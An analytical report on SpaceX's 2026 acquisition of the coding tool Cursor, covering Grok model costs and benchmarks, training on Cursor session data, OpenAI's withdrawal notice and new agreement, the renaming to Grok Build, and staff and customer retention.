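Cost was again the main attraction. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 averaged $4.69 per task on CursorBench 4.0, less than the most powerful settings of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1. On version 4.1 of the test, it averaged $10.19 per task, with 110 steps and about 90,000 tokens. If those are the tokens it wrote, they cost only 54 cents. Nearly all the rest must be the cost of reading, because the harness resends the earlier part of the session at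 each step. At $2 per million tokens, the remaining $9.65 pays for about 4.8 million tokens, or 44,000 per step, so long tasks can be expensive even with a cheap model.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by then, but Cursor's coding table leaves it out. Deutscher reported that GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 at designing chips. Grok 4.7 did better on GDPval, a test of office work, with a rating of 1,695 to GPT-6 Astra's 1,542. By late November the leading models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all newer still, so the September scores probably overstate Grok 4.7's current position.

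### Whose sessions SpaceX could use

Cursor's Privacy Mode setting determines whether a customer's work can become training data. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* that when the mode is on, Cursor won't train on the customer's data and outside model providers won't store or train on it. But if automatic checks flag a conversation for suspected abuse, the provider may keep it for investigation.

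When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store a customer's code, prompts and "editor actions" and use them to "train our models". Editor actions would include the acceptances, rejections and deletions that make the records useful.

Cursor's terms of service allow training only if the customer explicitly agrees, according to *Model Training Opt-Out* by ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and compares versions. Turning off Privacy Mode presumably counts as agreement. Large companies can also negotiate their own contracts, which they rarely publish, so outsiders can't check whether any permit training. The records probably come mostly from individuals and small teams, whose projects may differ a good deal from a bank's payment system.

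It is less clear that these customers agreed to help train Grok. SpaceX's AI unit and Anysphere were separate companies when Grok 4.5 came out. The training data for Grok 4.6 ended in June, so it also dates from before the sale closed. Cursor's entry in Slack's app directory still lists "XAI" as an outside supplier, and it includes a promise that code data would be used "never for third-party training", even with Privacy Mode off. Anysphere could answer that Grok 4.5 was one of "our models" because the two companies developed it together, but a customer who read the Slack entry would hardly have expected that.

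The European disclosure doesn't clear this up. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names Cursor workflow data as a source for Grok 4.6, but its section on user data mentions only people's interactions with Grok, and its section on data from other companies doesn't mention Cursor.

SpaceX also gives no details of how it anonymised the records. Removing account names is easy, but comments, file names and web addresses in code can still identify the company that wrote it.

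### What changed around the sale

The rules on training stayed the same. Cursor's data page of 3 September, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*, has the same wording for Privacy Mode on and off as the June version. Several other passages changed:

- **June:** Cursor withdrew an older version of Privacy Mode, ConductAtlas recorded.
- **July:** Cursor removed a sentence about sharing prompts with the providers of models that customers select. An exemption for accounts opened before 15 October 2025 went with it, and SpaceXAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic on the list of providers whose policies customers should read, as a comparison by ConductAtlas (2026) shows.
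- **August:** Two weeks after the sale closed, Cursor deleted some wording about how it processes and keeps customers' code, according to ConductAtlas.
- **October:** Cursor's separate privacy policy lost a statement that the company does not "sell" or "share" personal data for targeted advertising, ConductAtlas found.

The July change was probably not as bad as it looks. The exemption limited the sharing described in the deleted sentence, so it had no purpose without that sentence. But customers with older accounts lost a written promise, and the page now has less information about where their prompts go.

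The sale may have mattered more than any of these edits. ConductAtlas' *Affiliate Personal Data Sharing* shows that in May, Cursor's privacy policy already allowed it to share personal data with affiliates, including any company that controls it. SpaceX became such a company on 14 August, so Cursor didn't have to change the policy to cover it.

In June, *Warning* (Penn, 2026) advised anyone who used Cursor for private work without an enterprise contract to find another product and request deletion of their data before the sale closed. Penn considered Cursor's privacy terms for these users much stronger than Grok's. His advice came too late for some records, because SpaceX was already training on Cursor data and deleting a stored session doesn't remove what a finished model has learned from it.

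SpaceX's record gave customers reason to worry. In January its Starlink service began allowing customers' personal information to be used to train AI models, according to Duong's *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally* (2026). In July a security researcher found that the first version of Grok Build, SpaceX's terminal tool, was uploading far more of its users' code than it needed. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that the uploads then appeared to stop and that the company promised to delete all the user data it had received. Programmers whose code contained passwords might still have to change them. The fault was in Grok Build, not Cursor, but SpaceX took control of Cursor five weeks later.

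### Cursor's data or more computing power?

Too much changed between the older Groks and Grok 4.5 to credit any one change. According to BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model*, the new base model had 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), three times as many as the model it replaced. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* reported that SpaceX trained it on tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips and filtered the data more carefully. SpaceX also had Cursor's records and help from Anysphere's engineers.

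Results outside programming suggest that Grok 4.5's size and general training account for much of its improvement. On GDPval, Grok 4.3 was rated 1,085 and Grok 4.5 about 1,535. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 450-point gap means graders would prefer the newer model's work about 93% of the time. Records of people editing code are unlikely to explain most of such a large gain in writing reports and preparing spreadsheets. They may have helped indirectly, though, because agents often do office work by writing and running small programs, as SpaceX argues in the Grok 4.6 model card.

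Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.5 make a cleaner comparison, because the newer model started from the older one and was about the same size. Grok 4.6 gained 12 points on DeepSWE and 10 on Terminal-Bench, but only 3 on CursorBench at the same effort setting. If additional Cursor data had driven the improvement, the largest gain should have been on CursorBench, whose tasks are most like Cursor sessions. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the tests differ in difficulty and Grok 4.5 already scored 67% on CursorBench, which left less room to improve.

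The companies themselves mostly attribute the models' performance to computing power and training methods. When the sale closed, Cursor presented Grok 4.6 as an early result of working with SpaceX and its chips. SpaceX attributed Grok 4.7's performance to the larger base model and harder, longer training.

The best evidence for Anysphere's contribution is Composer 2.5, which it had built on a Chinese base model. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, and Grok 4.5, which has a completely different base, scored 78%. Anysphere's data and methods seem to bring different models to a similar level. But the comparison doesn't separate the data from the methods, which include training a model inside the harness it will use. SpaceX also helped with Composer 2.5, which Musk said was "partially trained on Colossus 2", according to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*.

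Larger size and longer training therefore probably explain most of the general improvement since Grok 4.3, and Anysphere's data and expertise a smaller part, mainly in coding. No public results show more exactly how much each contributed.

SpaceX could find out by going back to the base model as it was before the supplemental stage and training four copies of it. Two would get public code and generated examples. In the other two, Cursor's records would replace part of that material, so that the total amount of text stayed the same. One copy of each kind would train for twice as long. The scores here are invented to show how to read such a test:

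| | Without Cursor's records | With Cursor's records |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training run | 50% | 53% |
| Run twice as long | 57% | 61% |

In this example, Cursor's records add 3 or 4 points and the extra computing power adds 7 or 8. SpaceX would have to repeat each run because scores can move by a point or two by chance. It would also have to use a harness that neither company designed. It could run an inexpensive first version with small models. Outsiders can't run the experiment without the base model and the records.

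## Can Cursor still offer models from SpaceX's rivals?

As of early December 2026, Cursor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build on 30 November, still offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside SpaceX's own. In August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November because it did not trust the new owner. It did not do so, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX.

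### Why programmers wanted a choice

No model was both the best and the cheapest in 2026. A Cursor customer could give a hard repair to Anthropic's Opus 5 and a routine one to the cheaper Grok 4.6 from the same menu. The ranking of models changed every few weeks, and programmers whose tool offered only one company's models had to learn a new tool whenever a competitor released a better one.

SpaceX's newest model, Grok 4.5, was not yet available in the European Union when it came out in July, Axios reported, so programmers there still depended on Composer and other companies' models.

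A company that makes both the model and the harness can fit each to the other, as OpenAI does with Codex and Anthropic does with Claude Code. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) contrasts this "tight coupling" with Cursor's looser arrangement, which gave customers more choice of models but left Cursor more exposed to its suppliers' decisions about price and access.

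The sale increased that exposure. Anysphere already competed with its suppliers' coding tools, but SpaceX also trains Grok to compete with their main models. Whenever a customer used a rival's model in Cursor, a SpaceX subsidiary would handle both the question and the answer. In the merger agreement, SpaceX accepted the risk that a supplier would leave because of the deal.

### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

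In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. A change-of-control clause in their contract gave OpenAI "a limited time window" to cancel after a sale, and OpenAI described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get no new ones, including Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

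The proposed date was 76 days after the announcement and exactly 90 days after the closing. The window was therefore probably 90 days, though OpenAI did not publish the clause.

OpenAI wrote that it "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, and it gave two examples from Musk's other companies, both of which now belong to SpaceX:

- **Twitter.** After Musk bought the social network, it broke a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI did not describe the breach, but linked to a New York Times article from April 2023.
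- **xAI.** The company violated OpenAI's terms by training its models on the output of OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, Musk admitted this under oath earlier in 2026. OpenAI added that xAI's own terms were similar.

OpenAI also argued that Astra's abilities gave it more responsibility for how customers used the model. OpenAI usually relies on a custom contract with a partner as large as SpaceX to cover safety and compliance with its terms. It had one with Cursor, but signed it when Cursor belonged to a startup. OpenAI praised Cursor's team and did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rules.

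Musk replied on X that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Truell, by then a SpaceX executive, was more conciliatory, writing that Cursor was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter and had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Within hours, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised more computing power for Claude models in Cursor.

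### How much was 5% of the traffic?

Many people on X found Truell's figure laughably low. It may be accurate but not very informative, because he did not explain what he meant by traffic.

Suppose a programmer receives 400 Tab suggestions in a day and sends 40 requests to agents, 8 of them to an OpenAI model. OpenAI handles 20% of the agent requests but less than 2% of the suggestions and requests combined. For its combined share to be 5%, OpenAI would have to handle 22 of the 40 agent requests. But if Truell left Tab out of his count, OpenAI really was a minor supplier.

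A low share for OpenAI is plausible, because Cursor gave customers reasons to choose its own models. Cursor's documentation page *Grok 4.6* puts Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Composer 2.5 in a pool of "Cursor Models" on individual and team plans. Cursor also sold Grok 4.6 at half price for a week from 12 August, which may have lowered OpenAI's share if Truell's figure covered that week. For customers who used Auto, Cursor chose the model.

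If revenue were proportional to traffic, 5% of traffic would have brought in about $230 million a year at Cursor's August and September revenue rate. The actual amount could be higher, since a request to an expensive model brings in more money than a Tab suggestion.

The figure also dates from before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model was out by late September, but OpenAI's August decision kept it out of Cursor's own menu. The number of customers who used GPT-5.6 Sol in August is a poor guide to how many would have wanted Astra, or left to get it. Those customers could have switched to Zed, a competing code editor that offers both Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on its main paid plans. Zed charges 10% more for Fable than Anthropic does, or $8.80 instead of $8 per million tokens read. Cursor would probably have lost more than 5% of its business if it had lost OpenAI for good.

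The damage would also have varied between users. Gear Live (2026) expected a programmer working alone with Cursor's default settings to be only mildly annoyed. A team that had built its code reviews, agents or scripted jobs around an OpenAI model had about ten weeks to test a replacement.

### What customers could do with their own keys

OpenAI did not plan to shut its models out of the Cursor app completely. Around the time of the notice, OpenAI published a help page with three ways to keep using them:

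- **An API key.** This is a code that identifies a customer's account with OpenAI. The customer pastes it into Cursor's settings, and OpenAI bills the customer directly at its standard prices.
- **The Codex extension.** OpenAI's own coding agent runs in a panel inside Cursor. It accepts either an API key or a ChatGPT subscription.
- **A gateway.** The customer connects Cursor to an account with another company that hosts OpenAI's models, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

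A key or gateway worked only for chat and agents in the desktop app. It did not work in Tab, Auto, cloud agents, automations, the terminal version or programs that called Cursor's API. Teams used some of these for scripted jobs and unattended agents, so the customers who depended most on OpenAI would have had to switch models or move that work out of Cursor.

Using API keys could also be expensive, because neither a ChatGPT subscription nor Cursor's fee covered the usage. At GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices, a long agent task would cost about $11, so two a month would more than double the bill of a customer on Cursor's $20 subscription.

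The December agreement made these workarounds unnecessary for most people. They are still useful to a company that wants its own contract with OpenAI or a way to keep working if the two companies fall out again.

### The legal position of customers in Europe

European customers had little legal protection against the loss of a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) examined the European Union's rules on switching between cloud services. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave a provider on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, the old provider may not charge for the move.

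Suppose a software company in Hamburg uses an OpenAI model in Cursor to review its code and wants to keep doing so. If the rules cover Cursor, the company can move its stored work to another tool. But the rules only protect customers who switch suppliers, so they don't help the company keep using the model in Cursor if the model's supplier withdraws it.

The Hamburg company also has no contract with OpenAI for the models it uses through Cursor. OpenAI's notice period was longer than the two months' notice that customers must give under the switching rules, but only because of an agreement between OpenAI and Cursor that the company had never seen.

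It is unclear whether the rules apply to AI models. They define a cloud service broadly, but according to The Next Web, nobody has ruled on whether access to a model through an API counts. A ruling that it does would make it easier for customers to leave OpenAI, but it would not require OpenAI to keep supplying Cursor.

As a narrow exception, competition law can force a dominant company to supply a competitor, usually only when the competitor cannot manage without the product. That would have been hard to argue given Truell's 5% figure. Large customers can protect themselves better by negotiating with the toolmaker, for example for the right to cancel without penalty if it drops a model they rely on.

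### The extension and the new agreement

*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its deadline on 12 November and left its models running. Around the start of December, AlternativeTo reported that OpenAI had announced no new end date. For almost three weeks, customers could use the models without knowing how long they would stay available.

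The extension suggests that the companies were already close to an agreement. If OpenAI's right to cancel expired that day, OpenAI would have needed SpaceX's consent to extend it. SpaceX had reason to consent, since it would otherwise have lost the models immediately.

OpenAI announced the new agreement on X on Wednesday 2 December, minutes after SpaceX had announced it on Grok Build's account. OpenAI's models would stay in Cursor, and Astra would be added. OpenAI credited "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams and said the agreement gave stronger protection against misuse of its models and their output.

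The full GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, is now available in Grok Build, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dunya News. Neither OpenAI nor SpaceX disclosed the financial terms. SpaceX wrote that it was "committed to supporting a variety of third-party models".

The table shows the choice in early December and what else connects each supplier to SpaceX.

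| Supplier | Models in Grok Build | Other ties to SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2 | Years of litigation with Musk |
| Anthropic | Claude | Rents chips for $1.25 billion a month |
| Google | Gemini | Rents chips for $920 million a month; invested in Anysphere in 2025 |
| Various developers | Several open-weight models | None needed, because anyone can download the models |
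| SpaceX | Grok | Owns Grok Build |

Open-weight models are the most secure part of this list, because their developers can't take back the copies that SpaceX already has.

### Was OpenAI protecting its models or its business?

OpenAI's complaint about xAI concerned distillation, in which a lab collects a strong model's answers to many tasks and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab does not need the strong model's parameters or original training data.

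A laboratory usually has to think up tasks and pay for answers to get training data, but Cursor's customers do both. IDC pointed out that Cursor could gather a large stream of OpenAI's output on debugging, code review and other difficult work. Even a supplier that handled a small share of Cursor's requests could provide enough answers for a large training set. If a million people each sent ten requests a day to agents, and 5% of those went to OpenAI's models, Cursor would handle 500,000 of their answers a day. Many would come with test results that showed whether the code worked.

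OpenAI had good reason to take this seriously, because SpaceX had already trained Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 on records of Cursor sessions. Unless the companies filtered the records by model, some of the code in them probably came from OpenAI's models. That would not prove a breach, because outsiders don't know what Cursor's contract with OpenAI allowed.

IDC also saw a competitive motive. Cursor was one of the best coding agents for using OpenAI's models, so it competed with Codex. Without Cursor, programmers who wanted OpenAI's strongest model in a polished coding agent would have had more reason to choose Codex. OpenAI would lose Cursor's payments, but some of the customers would keep paying OpenAI through API keys or Codex subscriptions, both of which it directed them to on its help page.

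Parts of OpenAI's plan don't fit the safety explanation well. OpenAI offered to supply a company it distrusted for another 76 days, and customers with their own keys could have continued after that. In both cases, the models' output would still have reached Cursor's software. IDC responds that each customer with a key has a direct contract with OpenAI, which makes misuse easier to trace and punish. The limits on keys would also have reduced the output passing through Cursor, although they would not have made copying impossible.

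Under the December agreement, OpenAI supplied Astra, the model it had held back in August, even though Codex still competed with Grok Build and SpaceX had just renamed the product after its own model. Competition alone therefore does not explain the agreement. OpenAI says it got tighter control over its output in return. SpaceX could, for example, label every stored session with the model that wrote the code, leave OpenAI's sessions out of Grok's training data, and let OpenAI inspect the labels. OpenAI has not said that the protections work this way. SpaceX may also have agreed to pay more.

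OpenAI most likely used its right to cancel to get a better contract. If it had let the right expire, a competitor would have held a contract that OpenAI had written for a startup. Giving notice forced SpaceX to negotiate, and OpenAI got a new agreement of the kind it says it normally makes with large partners. Its distrust could still have been sincere, since a supplier that distrusts a customer has more reason to want strict terms. The rivalry made those terms more important, because any copying would improve a competitor's model.

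### Why Anthropic cut off Windsurf but not Cursor

Anthropic faced much the same risk from SpaceX and promised Cursor more capacity. It had been far less patient with the coding startup Windsurf, restricting its access to Claude in 2025 because OpenAI was moving to buy it. The sale had not gone through, and it later collapsed. OpenAI, by comparison, waited until SpaceX owned Cursor and gave eleven weeks' notice.

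IDC thought SpaceX's chips probably explained the difference. Anthropic had struggled to meet demand for Claude Code and its Opus models in spring 2026, so it had tightened usage limits and raised prices. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened the limits as soon as it announced its deal to use Colossus in May. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before. If Anthropic's need for chips and SpaceX's need for rental income could outweigh that hostility, they could probably also outweigh Anthropic's worries about Cursor. Breaking with Cursor might have put Anthropic's access to the chips at risk, whereas it had no such lease with OpenAI to lose when it cut off Windsurf.

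Ordinary business reasons may have been enough to explain Brown's promise, though. Cursor had been one of Anthropic's largest customers for years, and OpenAI's departure would have sent more Cursor users to Claude. IDC expected Cursor to depend more on Anthropic as a result. Brown made the promise within hours of OpenAI's notice, when Anthropic had the most to gain from looking reliable.

Google had similar reasons to stay. It rents chips from SpaceX, and as an investor in Anysphere, it was entitled to SpaceX shares when the sale closed. Cursor's menu still included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash in late August, and SpaceX added Google's models to its terminal tool in November.

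The leases do not guarantee that either company will keep supplying Grok Build. SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel the lease between them with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX took the chips back to train Grok, Anthropic would lose one of its main reasons to supply a competitor.

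## What happened to Cursor's product, staff and customers after the sale?

Cursor's team joined SpaceX's AI unit in August 2026 and took over much of its work on coding. On 30 November the product lost the Cursor name, but its editor, plans and prices stayed the same. Sales kept growing in the first weeks after the closing, so customers did not leave in large numbers straight away. There is too little evidence from the months since then to say how many stayed, or how the product now compares with Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot.

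### Cursor's team inside SpaceX

Musk first addressed Cursor's whole staff on the day SpaceX announced the closing. He told them by video call that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, summarises more of that report, which drew on five unnamed insiders. Musk contrasted the AI unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he considered dominant in their markets, and he praised Anthropic. He also said that AI models would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build them before other companies did. Pearl objected that this is little comfort to anyone who doesn't trust Musk to control them either.

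The staff moved to the AI unit's Slack on 17 August, three days after the sale closed. Managers encouraged them to visit SpaceX's Silicon Valley offices and to read *Liftoff*, a book about the company's early years.

Pearl also reports that 45 people had left Cursor since April, about one in seven of the 300 or so employees it had in June. Cursor was also hiring quickly, and its total headcount grew. The departures are weak evidence of how people took to working for SpaceX, because the sale closed only ten days before the period ended. Some of the 45 may have left because they expected the sale, and others for unrelated reasons. Those who remained had a strong financial reason to stay, since they would lose any unearned SpaceX shares if they left.

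The unit they joined had lost far more of its leaders. Wayt (2026), in *SpaceX and xAI*, reports that every xAI co-founder except Musk had left by 7 May, including the two who were still there in March. The unit's chief financial officer, Anthony Armstrong, had left in April. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit* says that more than 50 of the unit's staff reportedly left for Meta and the AI startup Thinking Machines. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive who ran Starlink, took charge of the unit and reorganised its engineers. He called the unit "clearly behind" the competition in a memo quoted in Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

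Cursor's staff therefore did not have to compete with an established coding team. Two of their former managers, Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg, had already moved to xAI in March after jointly leading product engineering at Cursor, according to FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion*.

Truell became senior vice president of AI software, Ehsan reports. Nicolls was also a senior vice president when he took over the AI unit, so by title Truell entered SpaceX near the top. The other founders' positions are less clear. Sualeh Asif was Anysphere's chief product officer before the sale, and Lunnemark had left in 2025. Coverage of the renaming quotes only Truell.

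### Grok Bot and a worry about confidential data

Cursor's staff were working on SpaceX's products, including Grok Bot, before SpaceX owned the company. Grok Bot is a personal AI agent that SpaceX's AI unit introduced in August. In the weeks before its release, Cursor's engineers found a potential problem, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

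An investigation does not prove that any data ended up where it shouldn't have, but personal agents carry that risk because they have to read someone's messages and files to be useful. If an employee tests one with her work account, the agent can open whatever she can, which may include a customer's contract or a description of the customer's security system. If the developer then stores the test sessions and trains a model on them, the customer's information ends up in the training data, even though the customer never used the agent.

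Cursor's Privacy Mode would not necessarily prevent that, because it covers what customers do in Cursor, not what an employee does with a document a customer has sent. The episode matters most for large companies, which brought in most of Cursor's revenue. They had checked its security before becoming customers, but it was an independent startup then, and SpaceX has a different business and trains its own general-purpose models.

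### What changed on 30 November

When the sale closed, Cursor wrote that the merged company would pursue larger ambitions "while keeping the work familiar". It gave no sign that the Cursor name would be dropped. SpaceX dropped it 108 days later to put its coding tools under one brand.

| Part of the product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop app | Cursor | Grok Build, with the Cursor logo |
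| SpaceX's terminal tool | Grok Build, on SpaceX's own harness | Grok Build, on Cursor's harness |
| Window for managing agents | Part of the VS Code-based editor | Rewritten separately, in open beta |
| Tag for calling an agent from other apps | @Cursor | @Build, from 7 December |
| Code editor, existing agent sessions, other companies' models | Available | Unchanged |
| Plans and prices | – | No change announced |

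The new tag affects teams that call the agent from Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub, or the task trackers Linear and Jira. For example, from 7 December a tester who describes a fault in Jira has to type @Build to have the agent try to repair it. AlternativeTo reports that scripts that call the agent through the command line or the API will keep working. Those scripts often run unattended, so breaking them would have caused much more trouble than a new tag.

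The terminal tool, Grok Build, changed more than the desktop app. It can now import a programmer's settings from Claude Code and continue sessions that began in Claude Code or Codex. A programmer who is halfway through fixing a bug in Claude Code, and has perhaps reached a usage limit, can continue in Grok Build without explaining the problem again. These features don't help people who have only used Cursor. SpaceX evidently wants to win over its competitors' customers and expects many of them to use several tools side by side.

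Cursor had also gained several features in the autumn. In September it introduced Projects, for long coding tasks that run with little supervision. In October it added Computer Use, which lets an agent operate other applications. For example, after changing the layout of an accounting program, an agent can now open the program and see that a column of figures no longer fits. Ordinary tests often miss such faults.

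### The rewritten window

When SpaceX announced the new name, it claimed to have rewritten the product "from scratch" and made it three to ten times faster. But the rewrite mainly concerned the Agents Window, where programmers start agents and follow their work, and which SpaceX says now responds three times as fast. Switching between long conversations used to take several seconds and is now almost instant, which may explain the tenfold figure.

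Cursor's old window depended on the internals of VS Code, which Microsoft designed for one person reading and typing in a few files. The new window does not depend on them and can handle dozens or even hundreds of agents at once, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), which summarised SpaceX's announcement. A year earlier, Cursor 2.0 allowed eight agents on a single request.

A faster window saves little time on a single task, because the models run no faster. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes over a task, and the programmer spends 30 seconds of that waiting for the window. If the window becomes three times as fast, the wait falls to 10 seconds and the task takes 9 minutes and 40 seconds, a gain of about 3%. Someone who supervises many agents benefits more. If she switches between conversations 200 times a day and each switch used to take three seconds, she saves almost ten minutes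 a day.

SpaceX used Grok Build's own agents for the rewrite. Faisal reports that a small team of engineers, designers and managers finished in a few weeks what they had expected to take several months. That is believable but hard to check, because the time saved depends on an estimate by the company that sells the tool. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, because the old window already showed what every button had to do and the team could compare the new version with it at each step. Agents would have much less guidance when designing a new product.

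In *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, Smith (2026) argues that checking the code is becoming the biggest bottleneck. Simple arithmetic supports this. If 100 agents each finish one change an hour and a programmer needs six minutes to check each change, she needs ten hours to review one hour of their work. She can keep up with only ten agents. Adding more would help only if other software did most of the checking or she accepted changes without reading them. Anysphere had bought Graphite partly to shorten this delay.

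SpaceX has released the window as an open beta and plans to give it to more users over the following weeks. The beta also tests the window, since thousands of programmers will find faults that a small team and its agents missed.

### Why give up a popular name?

The new name, Grok Build, fits with the other products SpaceX now sells, which include the chatbot Grok, Grok Bot for office work, the Grok API for developers and Grok Origin, where AI agents store code. The desktop app and the terminal tool also run on the same harness, so separate names would have made them seem more different than they are.

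SpaceX replaced the stronger of its two coding brands with the weaker. More than a million people a day used Cursor in late 2025, while the first Grok Build was a six-month-old terminal tool from a company that developers had been leaving. Ehsan points out that developers liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models, and that the Grok name could make them expect to be locked in. Truell answered that the company was "continuing to double down" on offering a choice of models. The agreement with OpenAI two days after the renaming gave his claim some support.

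The Grok name also brings controversies that Cursor's did not. Pearl recalls the chatbot's "MechaHitler" episode, when it produced antisemitic posts, and the European Union's investigation of sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Neither involved writing code, but a manager at a bank who has to justify her choice of supplier may still find "Cursor" easier to defend than "Grok Build".

SpaceX could have kept the old name and lost little. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 and still calls it GitHub. Keeping Cursor's logo suggests that SpaceX saw some value in the old brand. SpaceX hopes that programmers who like the tool will come to think better of Grok's models, but this depends on the models being good enough when programmers try them.

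The renaming was only five days ago, too recent for a survey to measure developers' reaction. Most published comment comes from journalists and investment writers, whose doubts about neutrality are predictions. SpaceX's share price rose 3.2% on the day of the renaming, but Ehsan found nothing to connect the rise with the new name.

### Did customers stay?

The best sign that customers stayed is that Cursor brought in $608 million between the closing and the end of September, a faster rate than in spring. A mass departure in August would have made that nearly impossible. But revenue can grow even as many customers leave, especially when customers pay by usage. Suppose a toolmaker has ten customers that each pay $100,000 a year. If two leave and the other eight start using more agents and pay $150,000 each, revenue still rises by 20%.

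Large companies also leave slowly because they usually buy software a year at a time. If Cursor's corporate contracts last a year and their renewal dates are spread evenly, only about 31% have come up for renewal since SpaceX took over, and just over 1% since the renaming. An unhappy customer whose contract began in July may keep paying until next summer even if its programmers have already switched to Claude Code.

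Individual subscribers can cancel within a month, so they are likely to leave first. But they provided only about 13% of revenue in May. If half had left, Cursor would have lost about 6 or 7% of its revenue, which it could make up in two or three weeks at its pace of growth.

The other figures mostly predate the sale, including Oninvest's figure that 64% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor. Even if SpaceX updated that share, it would be a poor measure of how much those companies use the product, because a company that cut its use from 5,000 programmers to 50 would still count as a customer.

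Oninvest also quotes Truell as saying that a University of Chicago study found companies produced 40% more code and completed 40% more of their planned tasks after switching to Cursor's agent. That would be a good reason to keep using a coding agent, but not to choose Cursor's over Codex or Claude Code, because the comparison is with the companies' earlier way of working.

Growth in SpaceX's AI revenue in the fourth quarter, which Ehsan suggests watching for, would be weak evidence that Cursor is growing, because SpaceX owned Cursor for 48 days of the third quarter and will own it for all 92 days of the fourth. At the same daily revenue, Cursor would bring in about $1.17 billion, or $560 million more than in the third quarter, without gaining any customers. If it lost a tenth of its business on 1 October, its contribution would still rise by more than $440 million. Outsiders could tell whether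 Cursor is growing only if SpaceX published Cursor's revenue separately, and preferably the share of customers who renew.

In October SpaceX began selling the X Subscription, which combines Grok, Cursor and the paid version of X. This bundle will make Cursor's customers harder to count. Someone who buys it to post longer messages on X may never open Cursor, but SpaceX can choose whether to include her among Cursor's users and how much of her fee to credit to Cursor. The number of people who give an agent work each week would be a better measure than the number of subscribers.

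### Grok Build and its competitors

Claude Code probably still has more revenue than the former Cursor. In February, Claude Code had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion and Cursor had about $2 billion. By August and September, Cursor's had reached about $4.6 billion. Claude Code would have needed to grow by 84% over the same months to match that, and would have reached about $5.8 billion if it had grown as fast as Cursor. Its growth could have been slower than Cursor's, since Anthropic was short of chips in the spring, but it had gone from nothing to $2.5 billion in its first year.

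The two revenues also overlap, because when a Cursor customer chooses Claude, SpaceX records the sale and passes part of the money to Anthropic. Cursor's revenue therefore overstates how much of the market SpaceX has won from Anthropic.

OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot are harder to rank. Customers can use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription that they may have bought for other reasons, so its revenue is as hard to isolate as Cursor's will be in the X bundle. Copilot reaches many programmers through GitHub, where their employers already keep their code, and a count of its users would include people who only occasionally accept a suggestion. Ranking all four would require one measure for the same month, such as the number of programmers who give an agent at least one task a week.

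Even a good ranking would soon be outdated. Programmers can now carry their settings and unfinished sessions from one tool to another, which makes it easier for SpaceX to attract Claude Code's users. If Anthropic and OpenAI add the same feature, Grok Build's users will be able to leave just as easily.

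## Has SpaceX gone on to buy other AI companies?

SpaceX has made no other publicly known large purchase of an AI company. Cursor took in one company, Firetiger, the day before its own sale closed. SpaceX also discussed a far larger merger with Tesla, but the talks ended without agreement on 7 December 2026. Most of SpaceX's AI spending goes to data centres, on which it spent $16.4 billion in the third quarter.

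### What commentators expected in June

Lazarus (2026), in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*, called SpaceX's newly listed shares a "supercurrency" for acquisitions and described the Cursor deal as the first demonstration of their power. PitchBook's Granda told her that the deal "shows the playbook", because SpaceX could now buy a company of that size without using cash, debt or the money from its IPO. Tammy Madsen, a business professor at Santa Clara University, didn't expect Musk to stop there, though she wasn't sure what else he would want to add.

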